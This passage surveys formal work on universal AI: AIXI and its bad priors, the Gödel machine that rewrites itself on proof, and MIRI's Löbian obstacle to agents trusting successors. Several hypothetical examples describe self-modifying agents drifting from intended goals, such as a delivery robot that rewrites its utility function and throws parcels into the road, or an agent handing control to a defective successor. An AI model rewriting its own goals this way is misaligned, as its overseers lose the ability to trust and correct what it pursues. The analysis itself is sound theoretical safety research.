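where *d* and *c* do not depend on the input. The factor of 5 comes from the restarts. Together they use at most 4 × *t*(*x*) steps, and they get only 80% of the time.

For instance, the schoolbook method for multiplying two *n* × *n* tables of numbers takes about 2*n*³ steps. A faster method takes a number of steps proportional to *n*^2.81. Given only the schoolbook method, Hutter's algorithm would find the faster one, or something better, and on large enough tables it would take at most slightly more than five times as long as the faster method.

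Inputs large enough to make the constants *c* and *d* unimportant are too large to process. Ignoring a further constant factor, *c* is about 40 × 2^(*b*+1) × *b*², where *b* is the length in bits of the proof for *p*. A proof of only 1,000 bits makes *c* about 10^309 steps. The constant *d* doubles with every additional bit in *p* or in the program that calculates its time bound.

Incompleteness further restricts Hutter's algorithm, which uses only programs that have a proof of correctness. Suppose the specification is a program that checks whether a given text is a PA proof of 0 = 1. If PA is consistent, the fastest correct program answers "no" immediately. But proving that the two programs always agree amounts to proving that PA is consistent, so an algorithm that searches only PA proofs can never adopt the faster one.

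### Priors that make AIXI misbehave

In 2003 Hutter described AIXI as free of parameters. He thought the choice of universal machine made only a slight difference, and considered the final cycle *m* the only significant arbitrary choice. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) showed that the choice of machine matters far more than he had thought. Jan Leike and Hutter described their results as entirely negative.

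Leike and Hutter's main construction, the dogmatic prior, can make AIXI follow almost any computable policy, such as always pressing the same button. The prior gives a large weight to an environment that behaves exactly as the original prior predicts while the agent follows the policy, but never gives any reward again once the agent deviates. Suppose this environment has about 99% of the total weight and the original prior has the remaining 1%. Deviating then has an expected reward of at most about 0.01, on a scale from 0 to 1. If following the policy has a higher expected reward than this, AIXI follows it.

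Experience never corrects the mistake, because the punishing environment and the original prior make the same predictions as long as the agent obeys, so their relative weights don't change. The agent would have to disobey to learn that no punishment follows. In a task that gives a reward of 1 for each correctly predicted bit, a policy that gets only every third bit right averages 1/3 per bit. AIXI with the corresponding dogmatic prior would stick to that policy, although random guessing averages 1/2. AIXI does predict well if it maximizes only the next reward, because a threat about later rewards then has no effect.

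The strange machine in the example above can imitate an ordinary machine with a translation program of only 7 bits, so requiring short translation programs would not exclude it. Those 7 bits raise the bound on the total squared error of Solomonoff's predictor by less than 2.5, but they can permanently determine AIXI's behavior. Translation in the other direction takes a longer program, though that program is still short if the dogmatic policy is simple.

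Another construction, the indifference prior, scrambles the agent's actions with a random key before they reach the environment. If the agent's lifetime is no longer than the key, every policy has the same expected reward, so AIXI has no basis for choosing one action over another.

These results also undermine the intelligence measure. For any version of AIXI, there is another universal machine that gives nearly all its weight to an environment where AIXI's first action leads to low reward forever and any other first action leads to high reward. On that machine, AIXI scores close to 0, while every policy that starts differently scores close to 1. A policy that does nothing can also score arbitrarily close to the maximum on a suitable machine.

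Hutter had also proved that AIXI is Pareto optimal, meaning that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Leike and Hutter proved that every policy has this property. If policy B does better than policy A in some environment, the two must choose different actions after some history. Some computable environment reproduces that history, then gives a reward of 1 forever if the agent chooses A's action and 0 forever otherwise. B does worse than A in that environment, so B cannot do at least as well as A in every environment.

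Leike and Hutter concluded that AIXI had no remaining optimality result that was both nontrivial and independent of the choice of universal Turing machine. They did not show that AIXI misbehaves on every such machine, and they regarded the machines in their proofs as unnatural. But the two-button example shows a mild form of the problem without any contrived threat. Whether AIXI ever tries the right button depends on the length of B's program, which depends on the machine. An agent considering whether to build an unusual successor would be in a similar position if its prior made the idea look bad, because it might never collect the evidence that would correct that judgment.

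### How incomputable AIXI is

Leike and Hutter (2015) proved in *On the Computability of AIXI* that AIXI is incomputable on every universal machine. The proof resembles Putnam's argument against computable predictors. If AIXI were computable, there would be a computable environment that gives a reward of 0 as long as the agent does what AIXI would do, and 1 forever once it does anything else. In this environment AIXI receives no reward, and its expected reward falls towards 0. But the environment always fits the data and has some fixed prior weight *w*, so deviating always has an expected reward of at least *w*. AIXI must therefore eventually deviate from its own policy, which is a contradiction.

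Hutter had described AIXI as limit-computable in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012). The 2015 paper corrects this for the original definition with an unlimited future, which counts rewards only in futures that go on forever. Some environment programs stall, as programs in Solomonoff's theory can, and the agent's history then ends. Suppose that one action gives a reward of 1 and the environment then ends, while another gives 0.01 and the environment continues forever without further reward. Under the original definition, AIXI ignores the reward of 1 and chooses the 0.01. This definition also requires finding out which environments continue forever, so on some universal machines even a nearly optimal version of AIXI is not limit-computable.

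Counting every reward, including those received before the environment ends, solves this problem. But two actions may still have the same value, and approximation may never confirm that they are equal, although it can eventually show which of two unequal values is larger. An agent that accepts any action within a small margin of the best does not need to identify ties. Leike and Hutter proved that such a version of AIXI is limit-computable. They considered limit computability the minimum requirement for an ideal meant to guide practical work.

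### Replies and later optimality results

Some defenses of AIXI do not depend on the results that Leike and Hutter overturned. In 2003 Hutter suggested regarding AIXI as optimal by construction because, like Bayesian solutions to simpler problems, it does the best anyone can given its prior. Sunehag and Hutter (2011), in *Principles of Solomonoff Induction and AIXI*, derived the agent from general requirements such as rationality and consistency over time. In his 2012 defense, Hutter called AIXI more a theory or formal definition than an algorithm. All of these arguments support maximizing expected reward under some universal prior, but the 2015 results show that the choice of prior matters a great deal.

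A natural universal machine would settle the question of which machine to use. Markus Müller looked for one by modeling a process in which universal machines simulate one another, with simulations more likely when they need shorter translation programs. He asked how often each machine would appear in the long run and found that no stable set of frequencies exists.

Other researchers changed the agent instead. Tor Lattimore's BayesExp adds periods of deliberate exploration to AIXI. Whichever universal machine is chosen, the average gap between its expected reward and the best possible from the same point shrinks to zero. In their other 2015 paper on computability, Leike and Hutter constructed a limit-computable agent of this kind, but they doubted that shrinking this gap was a good criterion. BayesExp has to take exploratory actions that it predicts will probably lose a lot of reward or be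 dangerous. An agent can also satisfy the criterion by falling into a trap, where rewards are low but no action is better than any other.

A stricter criterion requires the gap itself, not just its average, to become and stay small. Lattimore and Hutter proved in 2011 that no deterministic agent, including AIXI, can keep the gap below 1/4 in every computable environment. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (Kim and Lee, 2026) describes an agent called AIQI that avoids this limit by sometimes acting at random. AIQI is "model-free", meaning that it predicts its future rewards directly, without modeling the environment. In each cycle it predicts how much reward would follow each action and usually takes the action with the highest prediction. It cannot score a prediction until the rewards have arrived, so it rotates among several predictors, leaving enough cycles between each predictor's turns for the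 rewards from its previous prediction to arrive.

Kim and Lee prove that, with suitable settings, the gap eventually stays below any chosen size. If each reward counts 1% less than the one before it and the chosen size is 0.1, their theorem requires predictions 917 cycles ahead and a random action at most once in 10,000 cycles.

The proof assumes that the correct predictor is among AIQI's hypotheses. This requirement is circular because the rewards depend on AIQI's behavior, which depends on its predictions. AIXI avoids this circularity only because it cannot represent itself as part of its environment. A known construction meets the requirement, but it uses an idealized source of answers that no computer can provide.

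AIXI has an advantage over AIQI when another agent's actions generated the data, because it still learns to act optimally whenever some policy can, while AIQI may not. Kim and Lee also use their method to repair an earlier optimality proof for Self-AIXI, an agent that predicts its own behavior as well as the environment's. The earlier proof relied on unjustified assumptions, and the repaired version again requires occasional random actions.

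Traps remain a problem for AIQI, because the stricter criterion still compares the agent only with the best it could do from its current position. Suppose one of two buttons permanently ends all reward. With the settings above, AIQI presses that button at random about once in 20,000 cycles, so it will almost certainly do so eventually. From then on every action is equally good, so AIQI counts as optimal. Permanently handing control to a defective successor would be the same kind of mistake.

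## 2003 to 2012: the Gödel machine, which rewrites itself only on proof

Hutter's AIXItl cannot speed up its own search for proofs. Jürgen Schmidhuber, of the Swiss AI laboratory IDSIA, removed this restriction in *Gödel Machines* (2003). The paper describes a program that can rewrite any part of itself, including its proof search, once it has proved that the rewrite raises its expected utility.

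The program has two parts that take turns on the same computer. A solver does the useful work, such as controlling a robot. Any existing method can serve as the initial solver, including Hutter's algorithms. A searcher looks for a better program and a proof that it is better. Each part starts with a fixed share of the computing time, but a rewrite can change the shares.

Schmidhuber's earlier self-modifying programs relied on measurement instead of proof. They recorded their rewards and from time to time undid any changes that had not been followed by a higher rate of reward. But a program can measure a change's effect only after making the change, and fully testing a lifelong policy takes a lifetime, so a machine could complete only one such test. A proof can establish the effect in advance, and checking a proof is quick.

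### Axioms about the machine and its world

To prove anything about its own future, the machine needs axioms about itself and its surroundings. Schmidhuber listed six kinds:

| Axioms | What they describe | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | How each step of computation changes the memory | The computer moves on to the next instruction unless there is a jump |
| Rewards | The costs of computing and acting, and the value of inputs | An input of 11 adds 3 to the total reward |
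| Environment | Whatever the designers know about how the world responds | The world follows some unknown but computable probabilities |
| Mathematics | Arithmetic, probability and the handling of texts | The usual laws of probability |
| Initial state | The contents of the memory at the start, including the program | At step 1, bits 7 to 9 of the memory are 010 |
| Utility | The quantity to maximize | The expected total reward from now until the end of the machine's life |

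The axioms about the initial state describe the whole program, including the axioms themselves. This seems to lead to an infinite regress, because if the program stored a complete copy of itself, that copy would have to contain another copy, and so on.

Schmidhuber answers that a program can contain instructions for printing itself, which are much shorter than a full copy. An English example is: Write the following text twice, the second time in quotation marks: "Write the following text twice, the second time in quotation marks:". Anyone who follows this instruction reproduces it in full, because the first copy becomes the command and the second becomes the quoted text. The machine can similarly reconstruct its initial program from a shorter description and produce an axiom about any part of it on request.

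The Gödel machine can also turn observations into theorems. If it reads bits 6 to 9 of its memory at step 7,775,555 and finds 1001, it may add the statement that those bits had that value at that step. This lets it use information from its inputs and find out what a program does by running it. It does not read memory that would change during the reading, such as the record of which instruction is running, so it cannot directly observe some facts about its current state, although it may be able to deduce them.

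### The target theorem and the switch

The searcher keeps a candidate for the new program in a reserved part of the memory. A single bit, initially 0, acts as a switch. Setting it to 1 starts the transfer of control to the candidate. Before this can happen, the searcher has to prove a target theorem of the form

*u*(state at time *t* with the switch at 1) > *u*(state at time *t* with the switch at 0)

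where *u* is the expected utility. In words, handing control to the candidate at time *t* has a higher utility than continuing unchanged.

The theorem specifies a time because the machine keeps running while it checks the proof, and a change that is worthwhile now may not be later. Once the searcher has proved a target theorem, a checking routine confirms that time *t* has not passed, sets the switch to 1, waits until *t* and starts the new program. The new program can overwrite everything except what the hardware controls, such as the clock and the inputs.

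Possible rewrites range from a different division of time between solver and searcher to a completely new program. The machine might prove that it should run experiments to learn about its environment. Given a known lifetime of 100 years, it might prove that it should spend the first 10 building faster hardware.

### Dividing time among proof-producing programs

Schmidhuber's initial searcher runs short programs, which he called proof techniques, to produce proofs, whereas Hutter's designs go through all possible proofs. A proof technique can lengthen a proof only by adding an axiom, an observation or the result of an inference rule, so it cannot produce an invalid proof. A short program can produce a very long proof if the proof has a regular structure.

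The searcher cannot determine in advance which programs will succeed or even halt, so it works in phases. In phase *i*, it runs each program of *l* bits for up to 2^(*i*−*l*) steps, if *l* ≤ *i*. In phase 10, for example, a 3-bit program gets up to 128 steps and a 10-bit program gets one. After each attempt, the searcher undoes the program's changes to the memory. In the next phase, it doubles every program's step limit and includes programs that are one bit longer.

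Suppose a 20-bit program would prove a target theorem in 1,000 steps. It first gets enough time in phase 30, when its allowance is 1,024 steps. The programs are coded so that none is the beginning of another, which keeps their shares of the time from adding up to more than the whole. Phase *i* therefore uses at most 2^*i* steps, and the search takes at most about 2.1 billion steps in total, apart from the time spent undoing changes.

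Schmidhuber proved that this method is as fast as the best proof technique up to a constant factor. The factor doubles with each additional bit in that technique's program, so it can be enormous. But unlike Hutter's designs, the Gödel machine may replace this method with a faster one if it can prove that the switch is worthwhile.

### In what sense a rewrite is optimal

Schmidhuber's main result, the global optimality theorem, is that if the formal system is consistent and the machine rewrites itself after proving a target theorem, then starting the new program has higher utility than waiting for the searcher to produce an alternative later.

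The proof is short. At time *t* the machine can either switch to the candidate rewrite or keep searching. If it keeps searching, it may find other rewrites, so the utility of continuing already includes whatever those would bring. A target theorem therefore compares the candidate with every alternative the searcher would find later.

Suppose the machine would earn a total reward of 100 over the rest of its life if it never rewrote itself, and 120 if it switched now to program A, counting any later changes A might make. If the searcher would soon find program B and the machine would then earn 150, waiting is worth 150, so the target theorem for A is false. If the searcher would find B only near the end of the machine's life, waiting might be worth 101. The target theorem for A is then true, and the machine should switch if it can prove the theorem.

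"Globally optimal" thus has a narrow meaning. If a program C would earn 1,000 but the searcher would never find it, C does not affect the comparison. The theorem also does not guarantee that the machine will ever rewrite itself. Schmidhuber acknowledged that whether it does depends on the environment and the utility function.

Including the alternatives also makes target theorems harder to prove. The machine has to show that its own future search is not worth waiting for, usually without knowing what that search would find. *Ultimate Cognition à la Gödel* (Schmidhuber, 2009) gives an example that avoids this difficulty. A machine starts with AIXItl as its solver, which prepares for an immense amount of time before it acts. The best possible strategy in its environment is to press a lever repeatedly. A short proof shows that the machine should stop preparing and start pressing, since no later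 discovery could bring more reward.

Another of Schmidhuber's examples is doubling the speed of a subroutine in the searcher. Suppose 10^12 steps remain in the machine's life and the subroutine would use 10^11 of them. A version twice as fast saves 5 × 10^10 steps, while installing it might take a million. The machine only has to prove which option has the higher utility, without calculating either utility. If the new version produces the same results sooner, the machine can do this by proving that the time saved is worth something, perhaps because the solver can use it. Where even this is hard to prove, a relaxed target theorem that Schmidhuber proposed in 2009 requires only that the rewrite be at least as good as continuing without it.

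This reasoning works because the new searcher finds the same proofs as the old one. A searcher that finds different proofs is harder to justify, because its value depends on the rewrites those proofs will lead to. The machine would have to trust proofs it has not yet seen, which is where the Löbian obstacle arises. Schmidhuber held that his design already covers later changes, because a target theorem accounts for all their effects. That is true of any target theorem the machine proves, but it does not show that the machine can prove one.

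### Why consistency is not always enough

The optimality theorem assumes only that the formal system is consistent. But its proof moves from "the system proves that switching is better" to "switching is better", which requires the system to be sound for target theorems. Whether consistency guarantees this soundness depends on the utilities the machine compares.

Suppose that the machine's life has a fixed maximum length, that its rewards are whole numbers, and that its axioms give a finite list of programs for the environment, with a probability for each. Both utilities can then be calculated in finitely many steps. If switching were not better, the system could prove this by reproducing the calculations, so it would be inconsistent if it also proved the target theorem. In this case, consistency is therefore enough to guarantee that the target theorem is true if proved, even if the calculations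 are far too long for the machine to carry out.

Consistency is not enough when the machine's life has no fixed end. Suppose the machine uses the consistent system made of PA plus the false axiom that PA is inconsistent, and the system can prove that continuing would earn a total of 10. A candidate program searches for a contradiction in PA and, if it finds one, presses a button that gives a reward of 100. The system proves that the search will succeed, so it proves the target theorem. The machine switches to this program, searches forever and earns nothing. If the machine's life were limited to a million steps, the system could follow the search to the end and prove that it finds nothing in that time.

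A false axiom about the environment can cause a harmful rewrite even when all the calculations are finite. One of Schmidhuber's examples is a robot that needs at least a liter of gasoline an hour and has to find hidden depots. It earns more reward the longer it survives, and it can die by running out of fuel or falling off a cliff. Suppose one of its axioms wrongly states that the nearest depot never runs dry. The robot might then prove that it should delete its routine for finding other depots, because exploring risks a fall. Although its axioms are consistent, the robot would run out of fuel and die after the nearest depot ran dry.

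An observation can also contradict a false axiom. If the robot finds the depot empty while it still has some fuel, it can add this observation as a theorem, which makes its system inconsistent. It can then prove anything, including the target theorem for any candidate program, so it might hand control to the first program it considers, however bad.

Schmidhuber noted that probabilities avoid some of these contradictions. If the axiom gives the depot a 99.9% chance of having fuel, an empty depot is surprising but does not contradict the axiom. But if the true chance is 50%, the robot may still prove that it should delete the routine.

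### Improvements without proofs

Schmidhuber recognized in 2003 that the machine must ignore any improvement whose value it cannot prove. Its axioms may be too weak, or the proof may take more time or memory than it has. For some environments and utility functions, it can never prove a target theorem.

In 2009 Schmidhuber also considered Rice's theorem, which extends the halting problem to other questions about what programs compute, such as whether a program ever outputs 7. No program can answer such a question correctly for all programs unless the answer is always the same. Schmidhuber granted that, in this extreme sense, only "trivial" improvements may be provably useful. He replied that many respected theorems in computer science are trivial in the same sense, and that a machine with a limited life will meet only a limited number of events.

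He conceded more than he needed to, because Rice's theorem, like the result on the halting problem, does not prevent proofs about particular programs. Such proofs can cover infinitely many possible inputs, so they do not depend on the machine having a limited lifetime.

His other reply was that if a rewrite has no proof of its usefulness, "then humans cannot do much either". This is reasonable if the task is to find proofs, but people can also adopt a new version of a program because it does better in tests. A Gödel machine must keep the old version unless its axioms allow it to prove that the test results justify a change. A later system, the Darwin Gödel Machine, drops the proof requirement and tests its rewrites instead.

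Schmidhuber wrote that a Gödel machine will never get worse than its initial strategy, but the searcher takes time that the solver could have used, even when it finds nothing. If the searcher takes half the time, the solver needs a computer twice as fast to perform as well as it would alone. On a task with a deadline, this slowdown could make the solver fail.

### The claims of 2012

In his 2012 reply to Chalmers, Schmidhuber argued that a blueprint for universal AI already existed. He also argued that a Gödel machine would preserve its values as it improved itself, but that attempts to ensure that people build only provably friendly AIs were doomed.

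Chalmers's remark about large practical obstacles is compatible with the claim about a blueprint if a blueprint means a mathematical description. In *New Millennium AI and the Convergence of History* (2006), Schmidhuber had acknowledged that no practical implementation existed and that building one would probably require a careful choice of axioms and initial searcher. In *Gödel Machine*, a lecture for the website Serious Science, he says that the design in a certain sense formalizes Good's remarks on an intelligence explosion. The design describes precisely how a machine could rewrite itself repeatedly, but it doesn't estimate how often the machine would find a provable improvement or how large the improvements would be, and an explosion depends on both.

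The claim about values depends on the target theorem. Schmidhuber argued in 2009 that a Gödel machine can change its utility function only after proving that the change is useful according to the present one. As long as the proof is sound, this rules out the simplest kind of cheating, in which the machine adopts a "bogus" utility function that promises huge rewards for doing nothing.

However, a rewrite can replace the present utility function. Suppose a delivery robot's utility function rewards delivered parcels, and one of its axioms states that parcels leave its truck only when it delivers them. The robot could prove that a simpler goal, emptying the truck, leads to the same deliveries with less computation. If it adopts that goal and the axiom is false, it may start throwing parcels into the road, and it will judge further rewrites by the new goal. The design preserves values only to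 the extent that the axioms correctly describe what the new program will do.

The claim that friendly AI is doomed is about the people who build machines. A Gödel machine accepts any utility function that someone can write down, so if a practical version became public, users could give it many different goals, some harmful to others. A proof that one machine will keep its values does not constrain other people's machines. This supports Schmidhuber's doubt that all AIs will be provably friendly, but a proof could still be valuable for a careful developer's machine.

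### Attempts to build one

Bas Steunebrink, a researcher in Schmidhuber's group, tried to turn the design into working software. In 2011 he and Schmidhuber published a revised specification. They had found that the original did not clearly explain how to represent the environment, the rewards and the machine's lifetime in memory, and that its utility function, a sum over future time steps, was awkward to program.

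Their solution used continuations, a standard idea in programming. A continuation is an explicit description of what a program will do next, such as "run A, then run C if B gives yes, and D otherwise". The revised target theorem compares the continuation in which the machine waits until a chosen time and then runs the new program with the one in which it carries on as usual. The machine evaluates both with its present utility function, even if the new program would install a different one. Steunebrink and Schmidhuber warned that a machine with a badly chosen utility function would tend to become a poor program.

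They also described two ways to search. The machine can invent a candidate program and try to prove it is better, or it can generate theorems and check whether any is a target theorem. It can also combine the two, so the specification covers a family of Gödel machines.

A further paper in 2012 examined how running code can inspect and change itself. Steunebrink built a system called Sleight, in which programs can read and alter their own code, variables and the record of what they are currently doing. He told Muehlhauser (2013), in *Bas Steunebrink on Self-Reflective Programming*, that the system divides its work into such small blocks that on an ordinary desktop computer it has about 50 million opportunities a second to pause and inspect itself. A program can easily cripple itself, but it cannot crash the underlying system.

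In that interview, from October 2013, Steunebrink considered the technical problem of self-inspection solved, but the Gödel machine was still under construction. He was working on how to describe Sleight's rules of operation within a program that runs on it, because the machine would need that description to prove things about its own behavior. Nobody yet knew how well existing theorem provers would work for this. They are usually built on the assumption that their subject doesn't change, but here the subject would be a running program that includes the prover.

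Steunebrink doubted that anyone could simply start such a machine and wait for it to become superintelligent. He expected that people would have to teach, test and correct AI systems as they grew, much as they do with children, and was working on a separate project along those lines. He named the possible implications of Löb's theorem as one of the remaining theoretical hurdles for the Gödel machine.

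## 2013 to 2015: why a proof-based machine cannot trust its equal

Once a Gödel machine has rewritten its proof search, its behavior depends on proofs that nobody has seen yet. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013), in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, isolated this problem by studying a machine that builds another machine. They called an agent design "tiling" if its agents approve building very similar agents, which can then do the same, like tiles repeating in a pattern. They refined the work at workshops of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that studied how to keep self-improving AI safe.

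### The parent, the child and the missing step

Suppose a parent machine wants to build a child to run a nuclear reactor. The goal *G* is that the reactor never overheats. Both machines reason in the same formal system *T*, and the child performs an action *b* only after finding a proof in *T* of *b* → *G*, which means that if *b* happens, the reactor never overheats. Before building the child, the parent wants to prove that whatever the child does will be safe. The natural argument has three lines:

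1. If the child performs *b*, then *T* proves *b* → *G*.
2. If *T* proves *b* → *G*, then *b* → *G* is true.
3. Therefore, if the child performs *b*, the reactor never overheats.

The parent can prove line 1 by reading the child's code. Line 2 is an instance of the soundness schema for *T*, which is also the parent's own system. By Löb's theorem, the parent can prove line 2 for an action only if it can already prove *b* → *G* for that action. If *b* is switching off the cooling pumps, the parent would already have to prove that switching them off is safe, or find some independent way to rule out that the child will do it, and the argument was supposed to make this unnecessary.

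The parent therefore cannot approve the child, even though the child is exactly as careful. In MIRI's *Benja Fallenstein on the Löbian Obstacle to Self-Modifying Systems* (2013), Fallenstein, then at Bristol University, explained that this is strange because the designers themselves trust proofs in *T*. They would otherwise have given the machine a different system, yet the machine cannot use the same reasoning about its successor.

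As a participant in the online discussion *AI reflection problem* pointed out, the parent can still check any finished proof the child gives it. But to approve the child in advance, the parent must vouch for every proof the child might ever find. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (Weaver, 2013) describes a machine that builds an assistant to prove theorems for it. When the assistant reports a proof, the machine must check it line by line before acting on it, even though it already knows what the result of the check will be.

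If the reactor, the child and the child's lifetime were all finite and fully known, the parent could also simulate everything the child would ever do, and so prove safety without line 2. But a parent that could do this would hardly need the child. MIRI's *New report* (2015) announced a paper by Fallenstein and Nate Soares on the general problem, which they called Vingean reflection after the novelist Vernor Vinge. An agent that builds a more intelligent successor cannot predict the successor's individual decisions, so it has to reason about them in the abstract.

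### Trusting only weaker systems

Löb's theorem limits a system's trust in itself, but an agent can still approve a successor that uses a weaker system. *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) gives an example. Let *T*₀ be the standard axioms of set theory, and let each later system consist of the one before it plus that system's soundness schema. An agent that uses *T*₇ has the soundness schema for *T*₆ among its axioms, so it can approve a successor that uses *T*₆. That successor can approve one that uses *T*₅, and so on. After seven rewrites the agent uses *T*₀ and cannot justify another rewrite in this way.

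Starting with a stronger system allows more rewrites, but still only finitely many. An agent could begin with a system that combines all of *T*₀, *T*₁, *T*₂ and so on, which proves that each of them is sound. But its first successor has to use one particular system from the list. If that is *T*₁,₀₀₀,₀₀₀, a million rewrites remain. Starting from a larger ordinal does not change this, because every decreasing sequence of ordinals is finite.

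A million rewrites might be enough, and a program that lists the axioms of *T*₁,₀₀₀,₀₀₀ is hardly longer than one for *T*₇. A more serious problem is that each successor can prove less than its parent. Suppose the chain ends at PA instead of set theory. For each particular starting number, PA proves that the Goodstein sequence reaches 0, and it also proves that such a proof exists for every starting number. An agent that also assumes PA's theorems are true can infer Goodstein's theorem, but a successor that uses only PA cannot. The successor therefore can't prove that a program computing these sequences will always finish, even though its parent could rely on it to do so.

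### The procrastination paradox

Adding self-trust as an axiom is the obvious alternative, but it fails. The diagonal lemma lets us write down a system that contains set theory and its own soundness schema, but by Löb's theorem that system is inconsistent. Fallenstein and Soares show how harmless-sounding reasoning based on the same mistake leads to a terrible decision.

Their agents have a fallback action and a program called the suggester, which proposes another action together with a proof that its expected utility is at least as high. The agent checks the proof, follows the suggestion if the proof is valid, and otherwise takes the fallback action.

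Now suppose the agent wants to press a button and does not care when. At each step it can press the button or wait and face the same choice at the next step. The fallback is to press it now. The suggester proposes waiting and gives this argument: "At the next step, I will either press the button or have a proof that waiting is just as good. Anything I prove is true. Either way, the button gets pressed, so I can wait." The agent accepts the argument and waits. It accepts the same argument at every later step, so it never presses the button.

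An agent that uses ordinary set theory cannot prove "Anything I prove is true", so it takes the fallback action and presses the button. Fallenstein and Soares therefore see the Löbian obstacle as how set theory avoids the paradox, and they warn that a good solution to the obstacle must not bring the paradox back.

The paradox arises only if the future is open-ended and delay does not reduce the value of reaching the goal. If the agent knows it has only 100 steps, it has to press the button by the last one, so waiting until then is harmless. If a later press is worth less, waiting is worse than pressing now, and no sound system will prove otherwise.

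### Endless chains of trust

Perhaps a system could trust a different system of similar strength instead of itself. *T*₀ would trust *T*₁, *T*₁ would trust *T*₂, and so on without end. Each system's definition refers to the next system, so the sequence looks circular. Stiennon's *Recursively-defined logical theories are well-defined* reports a proof by Will Sawin and Fallenstein that exactly one sequence fits such a definition.

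In the simplest sequence of this kind, however, every system is inconsistent. Let each *T*ₙ consist of PA plus the axiom that *T*ₙ₊₁ is consistent, and let *S* be the sentence "every *T*ₙ is inconsistent". If PA proves *S*, then every *T*ₙ proves that *T*ₙ₊₁ is inconsistent. This contradicts the axiom of *T*ₙ, so every *T*ₙ is inconsistent and *S* is true. PA can carry out this reasoning, so it proves □*S* → *S*. By Löb's theorem, PA then proves *S*, and so every *T*ₙ is inconsistent.

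Fallenstein, in *An infinitely descending sequence of sound theories each proving the next consistent*, describes a sequence that avoids this collapse, which she worked out with Paul Christiano at a MIRI workshop in December 2013. It puts a condition in front of each axiom:

*T*ₙ = PA + "if *n* does not code a proof of 0 = 1 in set theory, then *T*ₙ₊₁ is consistent"

For any particular *n*, PA can check the condition by calculation. If set theory is consistent, the check succeeds, and *T*ₙ proves that *T*ₙ₊₁ is consistent. But PA cannot prove that the condition holds for every *n*, because that would amount to proving set theory consistent. The argument about *S* needs this general statement, so it no longer works.

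Fallenstein shows that the sequence is consistent by first supposing, within set theory, that set theory is inconsistent. Some smallest number *n* then codes a contradiction. PA can verify this, so the extra axiom of *T*ₙ adds nothing to PA. Counting back from there, *T*ₙ₋₁ is equivalent to PA plus the consistency of PA, and *T*₀ is a finite tower of such additions. Set theory proves that every such tower is consistent, so it proves that if *T*₀ is inconsistent, set theory is consistent. If *T*₀ were inconsistent, set theory could verify the contradiction and so prove its own consistency, which the second theorem forbids if set theory is consistent. So *T*₀ is consistent if set theory is. The later systems must then be consistent too, because if one were not, the system before it would prove both the consistency and the inconsistency of that later system. The extra axioms are therefore all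 true, which makes the systems sound.

Trusting that the next system is consistent is enough for a goal such as "the reactor never overheats", provided that a computer can check whether the reactor has overheated by any given time. A claim of this kind, like the claim that a program never halts, is true if a consistent extension of PA proves it. *T*ₙ can prove this fact and the consistency of *T*ₙ₊₁, so the parent has line 2 for this goal and can approve a child that can approve its own child, indefinitely. Each system is still slightly weaker than the one before, but the usual measure of a system's strength is an ordinal, which cannot keep falling forever and so eventually stays the same.

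The guarantee is limited to claims that something will never happen, so it does not cover a claim that the agent will eventually press a button. Fallenstein and Soares found that it does cover some comparisons of expected utility. If later rewards count for less, and the weights have a known finite total, an agent can compare two actions over longer and longer stretches of the future, allowing for the most that the remaining time could add. One action is then at least as good as the other if no such comparison ever shows it to be worse, which is a claim that something will never happen.

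Yudkowsky and Herreshoff had already used a condition of this kind in a sequence where each system trusts the next about every statement. Fallenstein notes that their systems are consistent but unsound. For example, these systems prove that set theory is inconsistent. A series of agents using them could also put off pressing the button forever, each trusting the next to press it or to have a good reason for waiting. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's paper also describes a single system with an unspecified number *k*. As long as *k* is positive, whatever the system proves about *k* holds for *k* − 1. A parent can then show that a child's action is safe for one step fewer than the child has proved. The system is consistent however large *k* is, but it is hard to say what *k* would mean to the agent.

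Logicians had studied such sequences before. Łełyk and Walsh (2025), in *Descending sequences in reflection hierarchies*, credit Harvey Friedman, Craig Smoryński and Robert Solovay with a computable sequence of sound systems that each prove the next one consistent, and Albert Visser with a sequence of consistent but unsound systems that each trust the next about every statement. They also explain that a program can list an endless sequence of sound systems that each trust the next about claims such as "every request eventually gets an answer", but that no program can do this for claims such as "from some point on, the machine makes no more mistakes".

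The first of these results seems to conflict with the button argument, which also concerns an "eventually" claim. The two are compatible only if the proofs of trust in such a sequence repeatedly exceed every length limit that all the systems can prove to be computable. Agents with limited time would then fail to find some of these proofs and would press the button.

### Acting on what is assertible

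Weaver tried changing the rule for acting instead of the successor's system. If a machine may act once it has proved *A*, its designers could also let it act once it has proved that *A* is provable. This solves the problem of the assistant, because its report would now be enough. But it doesn't help a machine that has proved only "*A* is true or *A* is provable", since it may be unable to prove either half separately. It also fails when the machine has proved that every case of a general law is provable but cannot prove the law itself.

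Weaver's answer was a new symbol meaning "assertible", or perfectly justified. The system includes the principle that anything true is assertible, but not the principle that anything assertible is true. It also drops the assumption that every sentence containing the new symbol is either true or false. With these restrictions, the system proves that all its theorems are assertible, and that its own consistency is too. If the arithmetic it starts from is sound, it never proves that a false sentence of arithmetic is assertible.

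A machine could then act whenever it has proved that its criterion is assertible. But a parent that examines such a child can conclude only that it is assertible that the child's criterion is assertible, which is one layer more than the child needs. If the parent's rule allows ten layers, the child's rule can allow only nine, so the finite countdown returns in another form.

### The Gödel machine meets the obstacle twice

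Fallenstein and Soares treat a Gödel machine as an agent whose fallback action is to remain a Gödel machine. They argue this causes two difficulties. The first arises when the machine considers a successor that checks proofs in the same formal system. Approving that successor requires line 2, which the machine cannot prove.

The second arises even if the proposed rewrite is very simple, because a target theorem compares the rewrite with carrying on. A machine that carries on will act on what it later proves, but it cannot prove that its formal system is consistent. It therefore cannot rule out that an inconsistency will later lead it to accept an arbitrary policy that happens to be the best one possible. Fallenstein and Soares conclude that the machine cannot prove any action strictly better than its fallback.

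That conclusion is too strong. In Schmidhuber's lever example, pressing the lever earns the highest possible reward at every step, so even a future self that happened to find the best policy could not make up for the time lost by waiting. The machine can prove this without knowing what it will prove later. The difficulty remains when there is no such maximum to rely on, which is probably the usual case.

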